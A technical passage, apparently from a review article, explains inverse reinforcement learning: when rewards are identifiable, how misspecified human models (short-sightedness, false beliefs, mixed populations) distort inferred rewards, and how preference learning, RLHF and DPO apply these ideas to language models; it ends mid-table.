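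Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered this reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it under new transition probabilities did little better than chance.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run. The researchers inferred a reward from its movements, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned from the healthy ant scored −58.8 when reused on the disabled one.

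The inferred reward therefore transferred, but it led to a score only about 40% as high as the true reward did. *f-IRL* (2020), which used the same simulated ants, reports that its own runs of AIRL could not match the published performance. The theorem doesn't guarantee success in such tests, because it assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is more suitable for an ant that has to move forwards than for a customer deciding whether to pay. Rawat and Rust point out that in economics the reward usually depends on the action. An analyst can partly test the assumption by checking whether any state-only reward reproduces the policy. If none does, the assumption is wrong. The test can detect this when there are more than two actions per state, because the action probabilities then usually give more equations than there are unknown rewards,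 one per state.

### The graph of states

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) asked when the layout of an environment is enough to identify the reward from behaviour. They assumed that actions have deterministic outcomes, that every trajectory starts in the same state and lasts the same number of steps, and that the reward for each action doesn't change over time.

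The differences between trajectories' scores are then always identifiable, since they equal the differences between the trajectories' log probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that the rewards of individual steps are also known up to a constant. Each trajectory gives one equation, in which its score equals the sum of the steps' rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the trajectory includes that step. The analyst needs enough different trajectories to solve these equations.

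Suppose a mouse in a maze must cross between the left and right halves on every step. All runs of a given length from the same starting point then spend the same number of steps in each half. Adding 1 to every reward on the left and subtracting 1 from every reward on the right therefore changes all their scores equally, so we can't detect the change from the record. If the mouse can also stay where it is, some runs spend more steps on the left than others, and this ambiguity disappears.

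Kim and colleagues proved that, in environments where every step can eventually lead to every other, the rewards are strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon if and only if the cycle lengths have no common factor greater than one. A single place where the mouse can stay put is enough, because it creates a cycle of length one. A computer can check this condition in time proportional to the number of connections between steps.

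This works despite potential shaping because the runs end in different places. A potential changes a run's score by h(end) − h(start), so raising one end point's potential changes how often runs end there. The analyst must know what reaching each end point is worth, which Kim and colleagues assume is nothing beyond the rewards already collected. Cao and colleagues extended the result to other known final rewards and to some environments with random outcomes. The mouse must also plan as if the run will end when the experimenter stops it. Taxi trips don't meet these conditions because all the routes being compared end at the same destination.

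### When the data run short

All these results assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly they can fail when the policy is not known exactly. Their example has two states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for being in the second state. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second environment, their only effect is that one action in the first state makes staying there more likely by a small amount δ.

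The rank condition holds for any δ above zero, so perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward. But if δ is 0.01, the person would take this action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the same reward with its sign reversed. Telling the two rewards apart with 97.5% reliability would take about 190,000 observed choices in that state.

The mistake matters in a third environment, where the person's action in the second state determines whether they stay there. The person is predicted to leave that state 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% under the reversed one.

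Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle that measures how different the effects of potential shaping are in the two environments. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is this angle, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a simulated grid with wind from different directions, stronger wind increased the angle, and the inferred rewards worked better under new conditions. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and is often very loose. It also grows as the expert's choices become more predictable, because the expert then takes fewer of the rare actions that provide information about the alternatives.

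If the behaviour comes from only one environment, the guarantee covers only new environments similar to it. An analyst may be able to reuse a reward after a minor timetable change but not after a redesign of the whole bus network.

Researchers have also begun to pursue weaker goals than recovering the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer a reward in games where one player responds to another, so that the reward approximately preserves the responding player's best responses. Even this can be impossible if the analyst sees only one fixed pair of policies.

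### A check to run before reusing a reward

With records from two environments, the analyst can first compute the singular values of the combined matrix from the rank condition. These measure how strongly different combinations of potentials affect the reward. One is always zero because of the constant potentials, so Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the largest with the second smallest. In the two-state example with δ = 0.01, the ratio is about 1,450, which means that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

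The analyst can then test the prediction itself, even with only one environment:

1. Choose a range of potentials for each state and calculate the shaped version of the fitted reward for each combination, or for a random sample if there are too many.
2. Confirm that each version gives the same policy as before in the original environment. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code.
3. Discard the versions that contradict something known independently, such as a fare or the reward of a particular action. With two environments, also discard those that no longer fit the second record.
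4. Use each remaining version to predict behaviour in the new environment, and report the whole range of predictions.

For the commuter, potentials between −3 and 3 at the depot give predictions of 5% to 95% for the bus to the other stop, so the record barely constrains the prediction for that change. The same potentials all predict 27% after the fare rise. If other evidence shows that the walk from the depot is worth between −1.5 and −2.5, the range for the other stop narrows to 38% to 62%.

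## Checking whether people choose as the model assumes

These identifiability results assume that people choose exactly as the maximum-entropy model describes. If they don't, the model is misspecified, and an analyst can infer the wrong reward however long the record of behaviour is.

A good fit is only weak evidence that the model is right, because in a single environment a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy fits almost any behaviour, even that of someone who is confused or following orders. The model can fail a test only if the analyst restricts the reward, for example to a few features, or observes the same people after their circumstances change.

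### Short-sightedness

Suppose watching another episode late at night is worth +1 that evening and −3 the next day, because of tiredness, while going to bed is worth zero. Someone who gives full weight to both consequences watches 12% of the time. Someone who ignores the next day watches with probability exp(1)/(1 + exp(1)), or 73%. An analyst who sees the 73% and assumes the standard model infers that watching is worth +1, when its true value is −2, and an app that used this inferred reward would recommend the episode.

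Short-sighted people often change their minds when both consequences are further away. Suppose the viewer multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by 0.2. On the night itself, the episode is worth 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 to the viewer, who watches 60% of the time. A week ahead, it is worth 0.2 × (1 − 3) = −0.4, and the viewer chooses to watch 40% of the time. Ordinary discounting, with the same factor for every day, can't produce this reversal, because an extra week's delay would shrink the pleasure and the tiredness in the same proportion, and the larger of the two would stay larger.

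The remedy is to build the short-sightedness into the model, and a rough version may be enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on randomly generated decision problems and in a simulated driving environment. Applying the standard model to a biased person made the inferred rewards much worse. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than the standard model. Assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness also gave better results than assuming none.

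### False beliefs and hidden constraints

Economists and machine learning researchers assume that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs, as Rawat and Rust explain. In practice, analysts often also assume that those beliefs are correct.

Suppose a bridge route takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 30, but a driver thinks the bridge takes 40 because of roadworks that ended last month. If each minute of travel lowers a route's reward by 0.2, the bridge seems worse by 2 and the driver uses it 12% of the time. An analyst who knows the true times would expect 88%. If the weight on travel time is already known from other trips, the fitted model gives bridges a penalty of 4, which wrongly implies that the driver would travel 20 extra minutes to avoid one. If travel time is the only feature, the model fits this choice by giving minutes a positive weight, which wrongly implies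 that the driver prefers longer trips.

The analyst can detect a false belief by watching how the driver's choices change with better information. If bridge use jumps from 12% to 88% after the driver installs a traffic app, a dislike of bridges can't explain why the driver rarely used the bridge before. The analyst can also ask drivers what they expect, or estimate their beliefs along with the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites work by Reddy and colleagues in which learning a person's model of how the world works made the inferred reward more accurate.

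A lorry driver whose vehicle is too tall for the bridge will never use it, whatever the driver's tastes. The fitted weight on bridges then tends towards minus infinity, as it did for the driver who never took the toll road. Unlike a dislike, a constraint doesn't respond to incentives, so the lorry driver still avoids the bridge when the alternative takes an extra hour. But a very strong dislike produces the same behaviour until the incentive is large enough to overcome it.

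*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents an algorithm that looks for constraints by marking a place as forbidden if that makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. On a simulated six-by-six grid, it correctly marked the water that nobody could enter, but it also marked ordinary squares that nobody had happened to visit.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid with this approach. Forbidding an unvisited square removes some routes from the partition function Z but leaves every observed route possible, so the likelihood cannot fall. Only the threshold for "sufficiently" keeps the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited square. More varied demonstrations would help, because each visit shows that a square is open.

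### Groups with opposite tastes

Suppose half of all drivers value a motorway at 2 more than an equally fast alternative, and the other half value it at 2 less. The first half take it 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the overall share is 50%. An analyst who fits one reward to everybody concludes that drivers are indifferent. If the city then adds a motorway toll worth 1, this model predicts the share will fall to 27%, but it actually falls to 39%, because the drivers who like motorways mostly keep using them.

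In a mixed population, individual drivers are more consistent than the model predicts. They make the same choice on two consecutive days 79% of the time, whereas indifferent drivers would do so half the time. To detect this, the analyst has to know which trips belong to the same driver, because with only one choice from each driver, the mixed and indifferent populations produce the same record.

The remedy is to fit a separate reward to each group, even if nobody knows who belongs to which. The constraint-inference algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory came from each group and refitting each group's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability. The same calculation works for drivers. A motorway lover is about 55 times as likely as a motorway hater to take the motorway on three days out of four, so an analyst who sees this pattern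 can be 98% confident that the driver is a motorway lover.

In the grid test, the algorithm received 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from simulated travellers who preferred grass and ten from simulated travellers who preferred rocks. It recovered both sets of preferences, but the conditions were favourable because the travellers followed the maximum-entropy model exactly. The likelihood of a mixture can also have several peaks, as can the likelihood when rewards are modelled by a neural network.

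### Too many options

The way the analyst lists the options can also distort the inferred reward. Listing one option as two trivial variants doubles its weight, as noted earlier. Suppose a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking the bus does each half the time, and half the buses are red and half blue. An analyst who lists red and blue buses separately wrongly infers that the reward for driving is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than for either bus. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues proposed a model in which similar trajectories count together rather than separately.

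Having many bad options causes similar trouble. Suppose one route scores −1 and 100 others score −4. Each bad route is a twentieth as likely as the good one, but together they get 83% of the probability, leaving 17% for the good route. The reward inferred from a driver who takes the good route 90% of the time therefore depends on how many bad routes the analyst lists.

| Poor routes on the list | Inferred advantage of the good route |
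|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 |

The problem gets worse as the horizon grows. Suppose every junction has one good road and two poor ones, each worse by 3. The model predicts that the driver will choose correctly 91% of the time at each one. It therefore predicts that the driver will follow the best route on 39% of trips with ten junctions but on less than 1% of trips with 50. A driver who picks a whole route before setting off has no reason to do so much worse on long trips. An analyst can check for this by comparing the predicted and observed shares of trips that follow the best route, across trips of different lengths.

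The Pittsburgh researchers reduced the problem by limiting the list to routes the person might plausibly consider. Another option is to apply the exponential formula only to the next few steps, and using ten steps worked well in Google Maps. But an analyst who removes a route the person considered, or keeps one that was closed, creates a new error. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that such errors are sometimes catastrophic, citing *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021).

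### Which errors the inference tolerates

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors are harmless when an analyst with unlimited data assumes one rule for how people choose but the person being observed follows another. They counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

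By this standard, maximum causal entropy is robust to any error in the inverse temperature, but to no other kind. Assuming the wrong temperature multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the order doesn't change.

The model assumes that a person is equally careful in every state. Suppose someone makes one choice each morning and another each evening, and the better option is worth 1 more both times. If their inverse temperature is 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening, when they are tired, they choose the better option 88% of the time in the morning and 62% in the evening. An analyst who assumes an inverse temperature of 1 throughout will infer that the better option is worth 2 more in the morning and 0.5 more in the evening. The analyst would then give up three good evening choices to secure one good morning choice, although the three evening choices are worth three times as much.

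A weaker aim is to get only the best policy right. For the action model, which bases each choice on the value of acting perfectly afterwards, it is enough that the best action in each state is also the most common. This isn't enough for maximum causal entropy, because its soft values include a bonus for variety. Suppose one turn gives a sure reward of 1 and another leads to three options worth 0.5 each. The second turn has a soft value of 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.60, so someone who follows maximum causal entropy takes the worse turn 65% of the time. The older assumption of perfect optimality allows no errors.

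None of these models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that an error in either, however small, can make the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error would lead to a similar reward. The 2024 paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart on this scale.

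Suppose a person values a two-step detour at −10 compared with going straight on. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the correct value is 0.91. A reward of −1,810 for the first step and +2,000 for the second fits the behaviour perfectly under the analyst's assumption, because −1,810 + 0.90 × 2,000 = −10. But with the correct discount factor, the same reward makes the detour worth +10, so anyone who used it would recommend the detour, which the person avoids.

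The example for transition probabilities uses a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose the person's reward is −1 for moving straight right and +2 for either right diagonal, while the matching moves to the left have rewards of +1 and −2. Trying to go right then gives an average reward of +1, so the person tends to go right. An analyst who thinks the floor is dry concludes that the person likes moving right, but on a dry floor this person would go left. If only one step in 100 slipped, the reward for the right diagonals would have to be 199 instead of 2 to give the same average.

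When the error is small, both examples therefore need very large rewards that nearly cancel. If no reward in the detour can exceed 20 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the detour's value by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A reward close to zero and its negative produce almost the same behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a large reward may consist mostly of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

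### Worst cases and ordinary biases

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. For any record of continuous actions, they construct a person whose choice probabilities differ from the assumed model's by as little as you like, in every state and for every possible reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take the recorded actions, but only within an interval so narrow that the overall probabilities hardly change. A driver, for example, would need a bias towards turning the wheel by 31.4159 degrees but not by 31.4160, so the result is unlikely to matter in practice.

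They then prove a more encouraging bound. It assumes that the logarithm of the choice probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's).

Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error, but c may be very small. For a choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. If the possible weights include one at which p is 99%, c is at most 0.0099, and the error could be about 200 times the divergence.

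Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.90 and a true one of 0.89, the bound is 9.1. That is about twice the divergence between someone who picks an option 99% of the time and someone who picks it 1% of the time. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but a bound this large guarantees very little.

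The two pairs of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the large, cancelling rewards in the detour example, and they measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also find the curvature condition hard to interpret, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

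In the experiments, ordinary biases caused moderate errors in the inferred preferences. Simulated agents crossed a grid with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the difference between the agents' behaviour and what the model assumed.

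Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play a spacecraft-landing game, and tried to infer where each landing pad was. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then mixed it into the near-optimal policy that the analyst assumed. As they increased the imitation policy's share, the inferred location became steadily more accurate.

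This suggests that small errors in the model need not be disastrous, but the task was easier than most. It had only one unknown number, and the researchers improved their model by mixing in the players' actual behaviour. An analyst studying people's tastes would have to predict how the same people would act if they wanted something else.

### Learning the biases

An analyst can't learn the bias and the reward together from the late-night viewer's two choice rates alone, because they give two equations with three unknowns. Let a be the pleasure of the episode, b the value of the next day's tiredness and k the factor applied to anything that isn't immediate. The viewer chooses to watch 60% of the time when deciding on the night, which gives a + kb = 0.4, and 40% of the time when deciding a week ahead, which gives k(a + b) = −0.4.

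Suppose other choices, in which the tiredness is immediate, show that b is −3. Then either k is 0.2 and the pleasure is worth 1, or k is 0.67 and the pleasure is worth 2.4. The episode is a net loss in both cases, of 2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. A choice that involves the pleasure without the tiredness would show which is correct.

In work of this kind published by 2016, Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences together with specific biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which produces reversals like the viewer's. Such methods work only if the list of possible biases includes the real one.

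In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks, without specifying the form of the biases. They still needed a starting point, such as assuming that people are close to noisily rational or knowing the reward in some tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

### Separating wants from mistakes

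Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem can't be solved without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An analyst who knows the person's complete policy then looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed policy.

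Someone who always watches the extra episode may enjoy it and give too little thought to the next day. The same behaviour also fits someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit, someone whose only goal is to do exactly what they do, or someone who hates enjoyment, longs for tiredness and always chooses the worst option by their own standards. More observations can't rule these out, because each combination of preferences and way of choosing can predict the person's behaviour perfectly in all circumstances. A helper who relies on behaviour alone therefore can't rule out a reward under which its own plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

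Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with hardly any extra code, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation needs only the policy and a zero reward, which makes it nearly as simple as possible.

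They argue that a sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify how far each choice is a mistake. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even when the same person considers the same question twice.

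This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If brains really do work by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, the sensible explanation may be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, even if it is very complex. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists use simplicity to choose between theories, even though any history of the universe is compatible with laws that do nothing and a starting state that lists everything that will happen.

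The comparison with physics has limits, though. Any planner and reward that together produce a person's behaviour are enough to predict it. Separating the planner from the reward matters for working out what the person would have done without the mistakes, but people may not have anything in their heads that corresponds to a reward.

The replies also don't rule out the opposite explanation, that the person wants the reverse of what we think and plans to get the reverse of what they want. This explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the sensible one. An analyst could exclude it by assuming that people tend to get what they want, but that assumption can't come from the behavioural record.

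Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. MaxEnt IRL makes a strong normative assumption by fixing the planner in advance.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a measure of simplicity. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with both, he considers finding any reasonable approximation of what the person wants a wide open problem.

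More data makes predictions of behaviour more accurate, but even perfect predictions only let a machine imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of error to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people fall short of their goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

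### Demonstrators of unequal quality

An analyst can supply the missing information by stating how good each demonstrator is, which in MaxEnt IRL might mean giving each one a separate inverse temperature. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, proved that this can fail even if the temperatures are based on correct information about quality. They constructed cases in which some demonstrators, or a mixture of them, come arbitrarily close to optimal while the error in the inferred reward stays above a fixed level.

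Maximum likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. Lowering the inverse temperature for a weak demonstrator makes mistakes more likely under the model, but it doesn't account for mistakes that all go in the same direction. If most novices share a bad habit, the analyst may still conclude that the habit is rewarding.

Kim and colleagues' method has the analyst state the most by which each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible total reward, instead of assuming an exponential formula. It then keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. If the demonstrators are sufficiently varied, the optimal policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward, even if none of the demonstrators is near-optimal.

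If the limits on how far people fall short are too low, the method can exclude the true reward, and if they are too high, it excludes very little. Suppose a good option is worth 0.5 more than a bad one, and a novice chooses it 60% of the time. The novice falls short by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 on average. An analyst who sets the limit at 0.1 would infer that the good option is better by at most 0.25, which excludes the true difference of 0.5.

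The zero-reward problem also returns, because the set always contains a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules for choosing a reward that separates good behaviour from bad. With these rules, the method performed better than the alternatives in tests on a simulated grid and in fine-tuning language models.

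## Using the model to learn human values

AI developers could try to write human values down as a reward, but this is hard even for household tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Most people can scramble an egg, or at least recognise a well-scrambled one, without being able to define it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore turned to behaviour as evidence of what people value.

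Economists infer preferences to predict behaviour and compare policies. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars is among the highest in the world and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The economists inferred car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. AI developers usually go further and train a machine to maximise the inferred reward, which makes errors in the reward more dangerous.

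### More kinds of evidence

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the exponential formula also covers many other things people do. The analyst has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

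where r(c) is the average total reward of the trajectories that c stands for, and the sum covers all the options.

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
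| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | An equal mix of the trajectories that fit the words |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The behaviour that reward would produce |

Even the state of a room can be evidence of people's preferences. Jeon and colleagues point out that if shoes are lined up neatly by a door, someone must have arranged them, so somebody probably cares about having them that way.

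Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that continuing its task is worth 3 more or 3 less to its owner than stopping. If β is 1, the owner switches the robot off with 95% probability if continuing is worse and 5% if it is better. If the owner does switch it off, the robot should be 95% sure that continuing was worse than stopping.

The inference can fail if the model includes the wrong options. If the owner does nothing, the same calculation makes the robot 95% sure that the task is welcome. But if the owner was out of the room and could not have reached the switch, doing nothing is not evidence either way. Comparisons avoid this problem because the analyst knows which options the person saw.

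Jeon and colleagues also give a new justification for the formula. Suppose we know only the average amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. The maximum-entropy distribution over their choices is then the exponential one, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. For the driver with three routes to work, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.25 and β = 2 to about 0.12.

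### Comparing two trajectories

When there are only two options, the partition function has only two terms:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. The Elo system for rating chess players works in a similar way. In the three-route example, the toll road's exponentiated score is 0.0188 and the main road's is 0.0235, so the driver prefers the toll road with probability 4/9. These odds of four to five are the same as when the scenic road was also available.

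Fitting a reward to comparisons is an ordinary classification problem. The analyst doesn't need a backward pass or a sample of other trajectories, because Z sums over only the two the person saw.

Christiano and colleagues used this to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, while a policy trained on the latest version of that reward and supplied new clips. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight robot tasks. Results on the Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

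The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people could demonstrate one with that body or write a reward function for one.

The researchers made one change to the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that mistakes become extremely rare as the difference in reward grows. If one clip's reward is higher by 6, people should choose the other only 0.25% of the time. But people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is, so the researchers assumed that 10% of responses were random. This raises the predicted error rate to 5.2% and keeps a single mistake from distorting the reward.

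### Staying close to a reference model

This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train language models. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently, called the reference model. They train it to earn more reward but penalise it for moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as choosing a policy π that maximises

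Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where y is a reply to a given prompt and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. Here β is the strength of the penalty, so 1/β acts as the inverse temperature.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the aim turns it into

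β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

This is the general maximum-entropy formula, with the reference model as the starting distribution. MaxEnt IRL uses the formula to describe how people behave, whereas here it determines how a machine should behave. The table shows the result for three possible replies.

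| Reply | Reward | Reference | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| Adequate | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Excellent | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 66% | 99.99% |

### Cancelling the partition function

Z is easy to calculate for three replies, but a language model can produce far too many to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. As noted earlier, the backward pass can't combine them.

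Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid calculating Z when the data are comparisons. The formula for r(y) derived above includes the term β ln Z, which is the same for every reply to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

In the table, at β = 1, the adequate reply's probability is multiplied by 1.26 and the vague reply's by 0.46. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, which is exactly the difference in reward.

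Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, replaces π* with the language model being trained and adjusts that model until these differences predict people's choices as well as possible. It doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites later studies in which the longer procedure did better when carefully tuned, although DPO was more stable.

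The comparisons give no information about Z, so they determine the reward only up to an amount that can differ between prompts. We therefore can't use the inferred reward to judge whether answering one question well matters more than answering another.

Sun and van der Schaar count both procedures as inverse reinforcement learning, because both infer an objective from human feedback. Wulfmeier and colleagues use the term only for methods that learn from demonstrations.

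### Learning a reward from examples of text

A demonstration contains only one reply, so Z has nothing to cancel against. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out this version of the problem as finding the reward whose penalised optimum makes the demonstrated replies most likely. The log-likelihood of a reply is

ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z.

If the reward can take any form, solving this problem is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, which finds the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely. This is because any policy π is the penalised optimum for the reward β ln(π/π_ref), provided the reference gives every text some probability. To improve on fine-tuning, the analyst has to restrict the reward or change what the policy is trained to match.

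Wulfmeier and colleagues did the latter, with the consistency term described earlier. They fine-tuned models with between 250 million and three billion parameters, which improved performance slightly and made the text more varied. They also checked whether the inferred rewards measured quality. The table shows rank correlations between a text's total reward and a standard measure of its quality. In the second column, the rewards are the log probabilities of an ordinarily fine-tuned model.

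| Task | Inverse reinforcement learning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The figure for mathematics may be low because the scoring counts only the final answer. Training on demonstrations alone did not give consistent correlations, so the researchers also had to include some of the model's own output.

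Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, returned to the older idea of matching feature averages. They took features from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the language model and trained the model until its own continuations had the same average features as real text. On coding and translation tasks, this gave more accurate results than ordinary fine-tuning and roughly matched reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, without using one. Jelassi and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for leaving the reference model would give the exponential formula again, but they left the penalty out of their experiments. The method uses a great many unnamed features, so it is hard to read anyone's values from them.

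*rePIRL* (2026) adapts the sampling methods developed for robots and learns a reward for each step of an expert's reasoning.

The reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) is easier to interpret because it depends on only eight named features. These include topics, length, and helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model. The researchers trained a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own replies using these features, and used its output as the reward. They did this separately for replies to adults and replies to children. The 4,000 demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, not from humans as the title suggests.

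The next table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original three-billion-parameter model, excluding ties.

| Training | Win rate |
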